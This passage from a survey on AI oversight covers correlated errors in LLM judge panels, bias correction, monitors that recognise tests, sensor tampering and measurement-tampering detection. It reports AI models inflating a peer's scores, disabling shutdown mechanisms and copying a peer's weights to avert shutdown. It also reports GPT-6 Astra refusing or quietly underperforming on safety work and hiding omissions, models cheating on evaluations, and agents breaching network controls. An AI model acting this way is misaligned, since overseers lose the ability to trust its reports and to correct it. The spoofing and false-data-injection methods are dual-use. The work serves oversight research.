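| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 1.05 |

The formula leaves out any error that all the judges make equally on every item, because correlation measures only how errors vary together from one item to the next.

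Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured ρ for nine judges from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The pairs came from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged each pair. For each of 1,000 pairs, Kohli took the most common human answer as correct and recorded which judges got it wrong.

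The average correlation across the 36 pairs of judges was 0.39, which gives the nine judges 2.18 effective votes. All nine were right on 290 questions and wrong on 51. If they had erred independently, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one question.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli also simulated judges with the same individual error patterns but independent mistakes, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. When all nine real judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their mistakes had been independent.

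Ambiguity in the questions explains only part of the result. Judges may share a reasonable reading of an ambiguous question that most people happened not to choose, but the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli also tested whether the judges erred together merely because some questions are harder than others. Shuffling each judge's errors among questions of similar difficulty reduced the average correlation between judges' errors from 0.39 to 0.06, so shared difficulty, at least as people experience it, explains little of the correlation.

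The same pattern appeared on 1,000 pairs of AI answers, a task closer to what judges do in oversight. The panel was worth 1.99 votes, and its majority was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge. Finding the best judge requires knowing the correct answers, so this result doesn't support relying on one judge, but it does show that a panel's agreement is a poor substitute for those answers.

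More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped little. The Dawid-Skene model, which assumes independent errors, scored 70.7% on the main dataset, slightly worse than a simple majority. Across four datasets, neither that model nor weighting judges by their known accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Robust averaging can't correct these shared errors either.

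### Exposing a shared bias

If all the judges rate an answer highly, it may be good, or it may just be long and well formatted. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) proves that the scores alone can't always show which. In its model, quality moves the panel's scores in one pattern and a superficial feature moves them in another. An overseer who sees only the scores can't tell which pattern comes from quality, because the model would fit the data equally well with the two labels swapped. More answers or more judges of the same kind wouldn't help.

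The VoirDire method rewrites some answers to change a superficial feature, such as length, formatting or presentation, while keeping the content the same. It has the same judges score both versions, so any consistent change in the scores must come from that feature.

Suppose three judges give an answer 6, 6 and 7. Someone then adds headings and bold type without changing the content, and the scores become 8, 8 and 7. The simple average rises from 6.33 to 7.67. The first two judges both raise their scores by 2 in response to the formatting, while the third doesn't change its score.

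VoirDire records these reactions in a matrix G, in which each entry is the average product of two judges' changes. It then corrects a list of scores x to

x − α · Gx / λ,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of G and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. In the example, the four entries of G for the first two judges are 4, the rest are 0, and λ is 8. With α = 1, both versions of the answer get corrected scores of 0, 0 and 7, so formatting no longer makes any difference. With α = 0.5, the scores are 3, 3 and 7 for the plain version and 4, 4 and 7 for the formatted one, which halves the effect.

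The correction also shrinks real differences in quality on which the first two judges agree, because it treats their moving together the same way whatever the cause. VoirDire then chooses a weight for each judge, favouring combinations whose scores still separate one answer from another but change little in response to the rewrites.

Shin and Sala tested VoirDire on 12 datasets with panels of 11 or 20 judges, using 32 rewritten examples for each kind of change. Compared with the best earlier method on each dataset, VoirDire reduced the average scoring error by 7.4% on the six datasets with numerical scores and raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on the six with yes/no or preference labels. The largest gain was on Yelp reviews, where the average error fell from 0.69 to 0.51. VoirDire came second on only one dataset. None of the judges had more than 14 billion parameters, and larger ones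 may have less bias to correct.

A separate test added references or decorative formatting to existing answers and measured how far the panel's score moved on a scale from 1 to 10. VoirDire weakens these biases but doesn't remove them. References moved a simple average by 0.33 and VoirDire's score by 0.23, while formatting moved them by 0.51 and 0.30, respectively.

VoirDire can also reduce biases that differ somewhat from the ones the overseer tested. When Shin and Sala calibrated it on other kinds of decoration, such as numbered sections and icons, it kept at least 72% of its benefit against the original formatting and at least 91% against added references. But if a model trains against the corrected panel, it may learn to exploit a feature unlike any the overseer varied. The rewrites must also leave the answer's quality unchanged, which is hard to guarantee. Removing repetition, for instance,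 may make an answer clearer. The method still needs some trusted data. Shin and Sala used a validation set to choose the kinds of rewrite and the strength of the correction.

### Estimating a judge's reliability from a few items

Overseers often have only a few dozen or a few hundred items for comparing their judges. That is too few for the Dawid-Skene model when judges give scores instead of yes/no answers. On a five-point scale, each judge's error table has 25 cells, and with 50 items most cells contain fewer than five observations.

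Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, describes each judge with five numbers instead. The method, also called AGORA, gives every item a hidden quality θ and assumes that judge j gives a score of at least k with probability

σ(α_j · θ − β_jk),

where σ is the S-shaped function from the model of raters' choices. The thresholds β_jk record how strict the judge is. The sensitivity α_j records how strongly the judge's scores follow quality, and serves as a reliability score. If a threshold is 0, a judge with α = 2 gives at least that score to a good item (θ = 1) 88% of the time and to a poor one (θ = −1) 12% of the time. With α = 0.2, the figures are 55% and 45%, so the score is almost worthless. A judge's influence on the result grows roughly with α², and the method pulls the sensitivity of uninformative judges toward zero.

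AGORA learns all this from the judges' scores, without human labels. Ahn used human ratings only to test the results, by calculating the correlation between each method's ranking of the items and people's ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On 50 news summaries scored by five judges, the correlation was 0.550 for AGORA, 0.529 for Dawid-Skene and 0.526 for a simple average. With all 1,600 summaries, AGORA and Dawid-Skene were nearly equal, at 0.556 and 0.555.

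These gains are small, but AGORA is much better than a simple average at ignoring useless judges. When Ahn added up to eight judges that scored at random, the simple average's performance fell from 0.536 to 0.436, while AGORA's stayed between 0.543 and 0.562. Across 14 judges, AGORA's estimates of each judge's reliability also correlated fairly well with the judge's agreement with people (0.65 to 0.82 on three datasets).

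AGORA's model assumes that judges are independent given an item's quality. If most of them favor long answers, the hidden "quality" variable may partly measure length, and the judges who favor length most would then look the most reliable. AGORA is good for finding noisy judges, but it can't expose a bias that the panel shares. The overseer needs rewrites or human labels to detect a shared bias.

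### When a verdict decides another model's fate

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* is the best-known evidence that a judge's verdict can depend on its consequences. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, as a "critic" at a fictional company. The critic had to evaluate another model or manage the files that contained it, and doing the job faithfully would lead to that model's shutdown (Kahn 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). The critic only read documents about its past dealings with this "peer", and nobody told it to prevent the shutdown.

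Some critics raised a weak peer's scores to keep it above the shutdown threshold. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, made up elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct. In other cases, critics disabled the shutdown or copied the peer's files to another server. Some changed the scores only when they thought nobody was watching.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models protected their peers at rates of up to 99%. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer it had worked well with in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's files in up to 97%. These two figures are for actions other than grading, so they don't show how often a judge would falsify a score.

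False scores of this kind are hard to catch with an accuracy check. Suppose a peer answers 10 of 20 questions correctly and needs 12 to avoid shutdown. The critic only has to mark two wrong answers as right, so 90% of its marks are still correct. An overseer could instead check many evaluations together for a suspicious number of scores just above the threshold.

When the researchers varied the relationship between the two models, critics protected even peers that had been uncooperative, but protected trusted ones much more. The presence of a peer also changed how models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it had information about a peer and in 1% when it didn't.

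These results don't establish that AI models feel solidarity with each other. The setting was artificial, with an invented company and documents that drew attention to the relationship and the shutdown. The researchers list four possible explanations and don't know which is right: the models may have been playing a role, repeating patterns from stories in their training data, applying an overly broad rule against harm, or acting on a real motive to preserve other models. The models protected even uncooperative peers, which fits an overly broad rule better than it fits loyalty, but loyalty would explain why trusted peers got more help.

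Kahn describes earlier work at Google DeepMind that gives another reason for doubt. It found that models almost never schemed to avoid their own shutdown unless the prompt stressed how important their goal was. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, replied that her team's prompts contained no such language. Her reply answers that objection, but not the objection that the scenarios were artificial. The team also ran the file-copying scenarios in software that companies use to build AI agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often copied the files there too, but the situation was still invented.

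The measurements also need some care. The replication *Peer preservation in LLMs* used another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to extract the final scores from the transcripts. It also added a category for refusals, because some models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes openly declined to complete the task.

The motive matters less to an overseer than whether the verdict changes. If a model gives the same answers a higher score because a document mentions a shutdown, its scores are unreliable in that setting, even if it is only role-playing. But the motive affects whether the result extends to routine grading jobs that never mention a peer or a shutdown, since role-playing might disappear there and a real motive might persist. An open refusal is the easiest of these failures to handle, because the overseer knows that a report is missing.

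### Doing worse work without saying so

In August 2026, OpenAI staff using GPT-6 Astra for safety research noticed that it was abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. The company published its findings in November, and thezvi quotes them at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

OpenAI's researchers built pairs of coding tasks to measure the effect, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report. The tasks in each pair used technically identical code, and only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capability version. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

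The researchers then left out groups of runs to see what remained of the gap.

| Runs left out | Remaining gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those whose written reasoning stated an intention to hold back help | 4.7 |
| Also those whose written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

The step from 5 to 4.7 matters for monitoring because a monitor that looked only for a stated decision to hold back would have explained very little of the gap. OpenAI's monitors missed the behaviour in most of the sessions where staff had noticed it. Ethical doubts are a much better warning sign, but they don't prove the cause, since the model may express more doubt on tasks where it would do badly anyway.

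OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research. The simplest explanation is that Astra was too cautious. Some of the tasks involved training models to avoid monitoring, which may have looked improper to Astra, and adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by 50%. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. In some tests, one of the automated graders used in that training scored quiet underperformance higher than open refusal or full help. OpenAI has not established that this grader contributed to the problem. If it did, a faulty judge helped train a model that would itself be an unreliable source.

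This matters for judging because evaluating AI systems is itself safety work. IT之家 reports that when a researcher asked Astra to export data that included a grading model's reasoning, Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention the omission in its summary. In other cases it dropped some of the test examples from a safety evaluation. An overseer who measured Astra's reliability on ordinary coding would have overestimated how completely it did safety work.

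### Judges and monitors that suspect a test

Overseers often test a monitor by mixing seeded cases, such as recordings of an AI agent doing something harmful, into its ordinary work. These cases are the monitor's gold questions. The results may be misleading if the monitor suspects that the cases are tests.

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions when it suspects a test and 70% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 60% of seeded cases, the overseer measures

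0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%.

If it suspects a test in only 10% of real cases, it catches 72.5% of real harm. The test overstates its performance by 12.5 percentage points. In general, the error is

(s_seeded − s_real) × (c_suspects − c_doesn't),

where s is how often the monitor suspects a test and c is how often it catches harm in each state of suspicion. The formula assumes that seeded and real cases are otherwise equally hard.

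The error disappears if either bracket is zero. An overseer can achieve this by making seeded cases so realistic that the monitor suspects them no more often than real ones, or by using a monitor that behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test. A monitor that treats every case as a possible test would catch 95% in both settings, so suspicion alone does not cause the error.

Evidence suggests that current models often notice tests, but there is less evidence on how this changes their behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, tools for reading the model's internal state linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. An AI judge assigned the scores behind these figures, so they depend on its accuracy. Cheema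 mainly objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, an overseer knows something about s but not about c.

According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. These findings come from general tests of the models, not from tests of them as monitors. But monitors are often the same kind of model, so a monitor may be able to recognise a seeded case.

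During a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to accept malicious code. Newer models behaved better when AISI repeated the scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of better training or because they suspected they were being tested.

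A monitor can also fail because the material it reads has become less informative. Many monitors review an AI agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several of the properties that make this oversight possible are weakening. In the technical report behind the warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. A monitor's record on older agents may therefore overstate how well it will do on newer ones, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

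### Practical responses

The easiest response to a judge whose scores are influenced by their consequences is to hide those consequences from it. The overseer can remove the names of the models and any mention of what a low score will lead to. It also helps to have the judge mark each answer separately and let an ordinary program add up the marks and apply the threshold. The judge then has no information about whether one more point would change the outcome.

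There are limits to what an overseer can hide from judges and monitors. Huang and colleagues recognised a chatbot from its answers, which suggests that a judge might recognise a model by its style. A capable judge may also guess, without being told, that low scores usually have consequences. And a monitor that has to decide whether to block an action often needs to know what the action would do, so the overseer can't hide those effects, though it can still hide what will happen to the agent.

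Realistic seeded cases reduce the difference between s_seeded and s_real. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic builds some test scenarios from records of real internal work and supports them with realistic infrastructure. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may still recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and plans to keep other lines of evidence. An overseer can also vary the signs that a case is a test. If the monitor catches the same share of harmful actions with and without an obvious sign, c probably doesn't depend much on suspicion, and imperfect realism matters less. The monitor could still react to subtler signs that the overseer didn't vary.

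Asking the same judge again adds very little accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that repeated verdicts from small Qwen3 judges had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, so five verdicts were worth barely more than one. Going from one verdict to five raised the smallest judge's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Rewording the instructions doesn't solve this either. When Kohli did so for all nine judges, the panel was still worth 2.17 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the panel's worth to 1.94 votes.

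Repeated judging is more useful for detecting unreliable verdicts than for confirming correct ones. If a judge reverses its verdict when the order of two answers is swapped, the overseer should treat the pair as undecided or send it to a person. Rewording an answer can reveal that its score depends on style or on text written to influence the judge. But a judge that passes these checks may still be consistently wrong.

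Choosing judges from different developers makes their errors only slightly less correlated. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different developers. For a panel of seven, that difference would raise the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 2.1. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different developers, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A mixed panel is still worth having as protection against a fault in one developer's model. Five judges provide about 90% of the independent information that nine do.

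People make more varied errors than AI judges do. Kohli estimated that, on the same questions, ten human answers were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. Human review is therefore the most valuable addition to a panel of AI judges, and the overseer can limit its cost by having people review only a random sample.

Suppose an AI judge approves 90% of 100,000 answers. In a random sample of 400, the judge approves 91% and human reviewers approve 84%. The judge's approval rate is 7 points too high on the sample, so the best estimate for the full set is 83%. This correction works for any of the three causes of error, as long as the reviewers don't see the judge's verdicts and nobody chooses the sample until the judging is finished. But the reviewers can share a bias with the judge, since people also sometimes prefer the longer or more polished answer.

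Using the judge alongside people saves only a limited amount of human work. Kohli cites a theoretical result that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

A random sample is also poor at finding rare failures. If a monitor passes 99,000 actions and 50 of them are harmful, a random sample of 400 passed actions has only an 18% chance of including a harmful one. Reviewers should look more often at high-stakes actions and at cases where a second monitor disagreed or the first was uncertain. They should also keep part of the sample fully random so that they can still estimate the overall error rate.

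UK AISI uses an LLM monitor together with manual review to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models 475 times each and found cheating by all five. Asking the models was not enough, because less than half the time they both identified their own cheating and said it was wrong. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on examples of cheating that people had found, to estimate how many it missed. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. This is correct, because those examples can't be used to estimate how often the monitor misses cheating that people also overlook.

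## Sensors and measurements that can be tampered with

Overseers also rely on reports that involve no judgment, such as a temperature reading or the result of a software test. Someone with access to a sensor can make its readings wrong, and so can an AI system that controls what the sensor measures. Engineers designed the usual methods for detecting bad readings to catch broken instruments, and these methods can fail when someone alters several readings together.

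### Voting among sensors

Suppose three thermometers in a room read 20, 20 and 35 °C. The simplest method is to discard the reading far from the other two and average the rest, which gives 20. This works well if thermometers fail independently. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, two or more are wrong at once only about 0.03% of the time, and even then the method discards the third reading only if the errors in the other two happen to match.

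Suppose someone moves two thermometers next to a heater, so that the readings are 20, 35 and 35. The vote discards the 20, which is the only correct reading, and the engineer may send the good thermometer away for repair. Direct sunlight on two thermometers would have the same effect without anyone intending it. Voting depends on independent errors, and so does estimating raters' reliability from their agreement.

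### The residual test

Sensors can check each other even when they measure different things, as long as engineers know how the readings should be related. For a system whose readings depend linearly on the unknown quantities, the relationship is

z = Hx + e,

where x is the list of unknown quantities, z the list of readings, e the measurement errors, and H a matrix that records how each reading depends on each unknown. Engineers calculate the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, giving more weight to more accurate sensors. They then look at the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the actual readings and the readings that x̂ would produce. A large residual is a sign of a fault.

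Suppose water pipes A and B join to form pipe C, and each pipe has a meter. The true flows in A and B are 10 and 5 litres per second, so C carries 15.

| What happened | Readings (A, B, C) | Estimated flows in A and B | Residuals | Sum of squared residuals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All meters work | 10, 5, 15 | 10, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Meter C is faulty | 10, 5, 21 | 12, 7 | −2, −2, 2 | 12 |
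| Someone alters A and C together | 13, 5, 18 | 13, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

If the meters' ordinary errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the sum of squares exceeds 6.6 only 1% of the time when nothing is wrong. An engineer who accepts that rate of false alarms would set the threshold at 6.6, and the fault in the second row would trigger the alarm.

The alarm doesn't show which meter is faulty, because all three residuals are the same size. With more meters, engineers can scale each residual by how much it normally varies, remove the reading with the largest result, and repeat the test. Small errors can also pass the test. Without ordinary noise, an error of 4 in meter C gives a sum of 5.3, which is below the threshold, but it shifts both estimated flows by 1.3.

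### Errors that leave no residual

In the last row of the table, the estimate is wrong but the readings fit together perfectly. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that this is a general weakness of the residual test. Power companies run such tests on the meter readings from which they estimate the state of the grid.

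Suppose an attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any list of errors the attacker chooses. Hc is exactly how the readings would change if the true quantities changed by c. The best-fitting estimate therefore moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

This is the same residual as before, so if the original readings passed the test, the altered ones pass too, however large c is and wherever the engineer set the threshold. In the example, c adds 3 to the flow in A and nothing to the flow in B, so Hc adds 3 to the readings of meters A and C.

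To do this, the attacker must know H and be able to alter every meter whose reading is changed by Hc. With m meters and n unknown quantities, control of any m − n + 1 meters is enough to introduce some undetectable error. In the pipe example, that is two of the three meters.

A large grid can be much more vulnerable than this formula suggests, because most meter readings depend only on nearby conditions. The 2011 journal version of the paper reports simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters. In most cases, an attacker needed to control only 10 of them to shift one chosen quantity by a chosen amount.

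Real attacks would be harder. A grid's layout changes often, and normally only its control centre has the current one. Many meters are physically protected, and experienced operators might notice that something is wrong. The simulations also used a simplified linear model of the grid, which is less accurate for large systems.

The attack is impossible if the meters that the attacker can't reach are enough by themselves to determine all the unknown quantities, because any nonzero c would require changing at least one of those meters. In the pipe example, protecting any two meters is enough. But a grid with n unknown quantities needs at least n protected meters, which may be a large share of the total.

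### Recovering the truth from corrupted sensors

In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) found the exact condition for recovering a system's true state when some of its sensors are corrupted. If up to q sensors may be corrupted, any two different states must produce different readings on more than 2q sensors.

To see why, suppose two states differ in their effect on only 2q sensors, split into two groups of q. If the first state is true, an attacker can make the first group show what it would show in the second state. If the second state is true, the attacker can make the second group show what it would show in the first state. The readings are identical in both cases, so no method can tell which state is true.

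A difference can affect at most all p sensors, so 2q must be less than p. Errors can therefore be corrected only if fewer than half of the sensors are corrupted, which is the same limit as the breakdown point of the median. With three thermometers, the engineer can correct one bad reading but not two.

The placement of sensors matters as well as their number. If the engineer adds a second meter to pipe C, the four meters might read 13 for A, 5 for B, and 15 and 15 for C. Either meter A is wrong and the flows in A and B are 10 and 5, or meter B is wrong and they are 13 and 2. Moving 3 litres per second from one branch to the other changes only two readings, so the engineer can't correct even one fault. With two meters on A, two on B and one on C, any change in the flows alters at least three readings, and the engineer can correct any single fault.

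Taking readings over time can reduce the number of sensors needed to correct faults. With a single set of readings, correcting q faults requires at least n + 2q sensors, where n is the number of unknown quantities. If the unknowns influence each other in a known way, a change that doesn't affect a sensor now may affect it later. Fawzi and colleagues prove that 2q + 1 sensors are then enough for almost all systems, and that taking more than n rounds of readings doesn't increase the number of faults that can be corrected.

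The most reliable way to find the true state is to search for the one that explains the readings with the fewest corrupted sensors. This quickly becomes impractical as the number of sensors grows. If up to nine of 20 sensors may be corrupted, there are about 430,000 possible sets of corrupted sensors, and if up to 19 of 40 may be corrupted, there are about 480 billion. A much faster method minimises the total size of the residuals instead of the number of nonzero residuals. For several thermometers in one room, the result is the median reading. The faster method can fail in some cases where the full search would succeed, because it requires the uncorrupted sensors to respond strongly enough to every possible change in the state.

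The theory assumes that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. This is reasonable if taking over a sensor is slow compared with estimating the state. The theory also leaves out ordinary measurement noise, which can hide a small corruption.

### How satellite receivers exclude a fault

Satellite navigation is a familiar use of these methods. A receiver calculates its distance from each satellite from the time the signal takes to arrive. It has to work out four unknowns, which are its three coordinates and the error in its own clock. A clock error of one millionth of a second changes every calculated distance by about 300 metres.

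| Satellites in view | What the receiver can do |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | Calculate a position, but not check it |
| 5 | Detect that one signal is wrong, but not which |
| 6 | Identify and exclude one faulty satellite |
| 8 | Identify and exclude two |

The last two rows follow from the n + 2q rule with n = 4, and every row requires the satellites to be well spread across the sky. To find a faulty satellite, the receiver can leave out one satellite at a time and test whether the remaining signals agree. If only one combination gives a small residual, the satellite it leaves out is the faulty one. Engineers call this receiver autonomous integrity monitoring because it works without help from the ground. Aircraft receivers also calculate how large a position error could go undetected, and warn the crew if that error is too large for the current phase of flight.

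This protects well against a satellite with a bad clock, but not against spoofing, in which someone transmits false signals to a receiver. A spoofer can send a complete set of signals that match one false position. The resulting error has the form Hc, so the residuals stay small. Adding more satellites doesn't help if the spoofer imitates those too.

The receiver needs evidence other than the signals' timing. With several antennas, it can distinguish real satellite signals, which arrive from many parts of the sky, from those of a single transmitter, which all arrive from the same direction. A barometer can check the altitude, and a stable clock can reveal a sudden jump in the time. Accelerometers and gyroscopes can track movement without any radio signal.

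Each of these checks has a tolerance that a patient spoofer can exploit. Suppose a motion sensor's estimate of position can be off by 2 kilometres after an hour. A spoofer who shifts the reported position by half a metre per second moves it 1.8 kilometres in an hour, which is within the tolerance. The direction of the signals would still reveal the spoofer, however slowly the false position moved.

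Digital signatures also help. Europe's Galileo system signs its navigation messages, so a spoofer can't invent new ones. But someone can record real signals and retransmit them elsewhere. A receiver there then calculates the position of the recording antenna instead of its own, and the delay looks like an error in the receiver's clock.

### AI systems that alter their own measurements

An AI system may be able to change the measurements that determine its reward. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes two ways to do this in programming tasks. A model can alter the software or environment that runs the evaluation, or it can change the tests and expected answers used to judge whether a program is correct.

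Agents may also look for help outside the test. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents in internal cybersecurity evaluations got past network controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while searching for material related to their tasks.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of how an overseer could detect altered measurements. It defines measurement tampering as an AI system manipulating several measurements to create the illusion of a good result. In its setup, the overseer has a trusted set of simple cases, which people understand well enough to rule out tampering, and an untrusted set of harder cases. Some of the harder cases involve tampering, but the overseer doesn't know which.

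One of their four datasets consists of short programs about a diamond in a vault. In each program, one part represents a robber and another a protector, and both can change what the vault contains. Three measurements then check the vault: the greatest shine of any object in it, the greatest hardness, and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". When all three are positive, the example is a real positive if the diamond is still there and a fake positive if it is gone. In a fake positive, for example, a rock as hard as a diamond may have taken its place while other code forces the shine and description measurements to be positive.

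The other datasets apply the same idea to stories about an AI system that has to make a profit, to rewritten texts, and to computer functions that may pass their tests without being correct. For example, a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first one passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

### Techniques for finding fake positives

A fake positive is like an error of the form Hc, since all the measurements agree and the conclusion is wrong. The overseer can't detect it from the measurements alone, so Roger and colleagues tried to use what a language model learns when it predicts the measurements. To predict them well, the model may first have to compute whether the diamond is still in the vault, and its internal calculations may contain that information.

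Several of the techniques use a probe, a simple classifier that takes these internal calculations as input. In the table, "positive" means all the measurements are positive.

| Technique | How it works |
| --- | --- |
| Training on the trusted set | Train a model on trusted cases only, and hope that it learns to recognise the diamond |
| Training on all measurements | Train a model to predict the measurements in both sets, and hope that it is less confident about fake positives |
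| Trusted-set probe | Train a probe on trusted cases, using the internal calculations of the model that predicts all measurements |
| Probing for evidence of tampering | Train a probe to tell cases with conflicting measurements from trusted cases |
| Dirtiness probing | Train a probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted positives, and hope that fake positives look the strangest |
| Probing after concept erasure | Remove the information that best separates untrusted positives from negatives, then train a probe on trusted cases |
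| Exclusion fine-tuning | Train a model to predict each separate measurement in every case, but leave out untrusted positives when training it to predict whether all measurements are positive |

Probing for evidence of tampering relies on failed attempts. If an AI system hacks only one of two cameras watching the same vault, the recordings conflict and the overseer knows something is wrong. The overseer can train a probe on such failures, hoping it will also recognise successful tampering, when the recordings agree.

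Exclusion fine-tuning withholds the overall result from the model for untrusted cases where every measurement is positive, because these are the only untrusted cases in which tampering succeeds. The model then has less reason to learn that signs of tampering lead to a positive result. It can still learn from the trusted cases that the diamond's presence leads to a positive result.

Roger and colleagues measured how often each technique scored a random real positive higher than a random fake one. A result of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On the diamond dataset, the result was 0.93 for probing for evidence of tampering, 0.91 for dirtiness probing and 0.89 for exclusion fine-tuning. A version of exclusion fine-tuning without one of its two parts reached 0.90, so the technique probably didn't work for the intended reason.

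A supervised probe, trained with correct labels that an overseer would not have in practice, serves as a ceiling for the other techniques. The paper's results section says that none of them came close to this ceiling on the diamond dataset, but a summary table lists four as having come close.

The techniques did less well on the other datasets. On the stories, the supervised probe was almost perfect. Probing for evidence of tampering was the best of the other techniques but did far worse than the supervised probe, and exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. On the rewritten texts, probing for evidence of tampering beat the simple baselines but again fell short of the supervised probe. No technique beat the baselines on the computer functions, the dataset closest to a problem that developers face. Failed tampering leaves no clear evidence in the rewritten texts or the computer functions, so a probe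 for such evidence has little to learn from.

The main limitation of these datasets is that the tampering was created in advance, by people or automated prompts, so it doesn't adapt to the detector. A model that loses reward whenever its measurements conflict would learn to avoid partial tampering, leaving the overseer with fewer failed attempts to learn from. Roger and colleagues suggest creating such examples deliberately, by hand or with a model trained to tamper in a safe environment.

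*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a follow-up post, relates tampering detection to the broader problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. It predicts that tampering detection will be easier.

### What feedback on answers can't guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a limit on what an overseer can achieve by rewarding correct answers. Suppose an AI system answers questions about the wind, and the overseer checks its answers against a wind gauge. As long as the gauge works, reporting the wind and reporting what the gauge shows earn the same reward. They differ only if the gauge jams, when the overseer wants the system to report the wind but may have trained it to report what the gauge shows.

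The theorem shows that feedback on a system's behaviour can't guarantee honesty, even if all the feedback during training is correct. It applies if the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training and the training method doesn't favour one system over another when both perform equally well. Training may then produce a system that predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of reporting what it believes.

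A second theorem covers evaluators that make mistakes during training. A system that maximises its reward will always reproduce those mistakes if they follow a pattern it can learn. For example, if the gauge is jammed on 5% of training days and the overseer marks "no wind" as correct on those days, an honest system loses reward.

These results show only that such training can't rule out dishonesty, not that dishonesty is likely. They also don't cover methods that examine the model's internals, such as the probes. A second weather station would also help. Friedl and colleagues describe a gauge that jams at "no wind" while the evaluator checks answers against another station. A capable system then does better by ignoring the jammed gauge and inferring the wind from its other measurements.

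Researchers also need models that hide knowledge, so they can test methods of extracting it. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, trained models to underperform deliberately when they think the overseer doesn't know the answer, and to answer properly otherwise. Gold questions would not catch such a model if it could tell which answers the overseer knows. The strongest of these models resists attempts to extract its knowledge much better than earlier models of this kind did. Because the researchers trained this behaviour on purpose, their results don't show how common it is in ordinary models.

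### Agents that produce their own evidence

AI research agents can run an experiment, measure the outcome and write the report, so they control both the result and the evidence for it. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 38 research tasks without telling them to cheat. The models gained credit by exploiting the evaluation in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended tasks and 2.9% of attempts at tasks that required a specific working program. In one open-ended task, every model that attempted it designed its own evaluation and graded itself.

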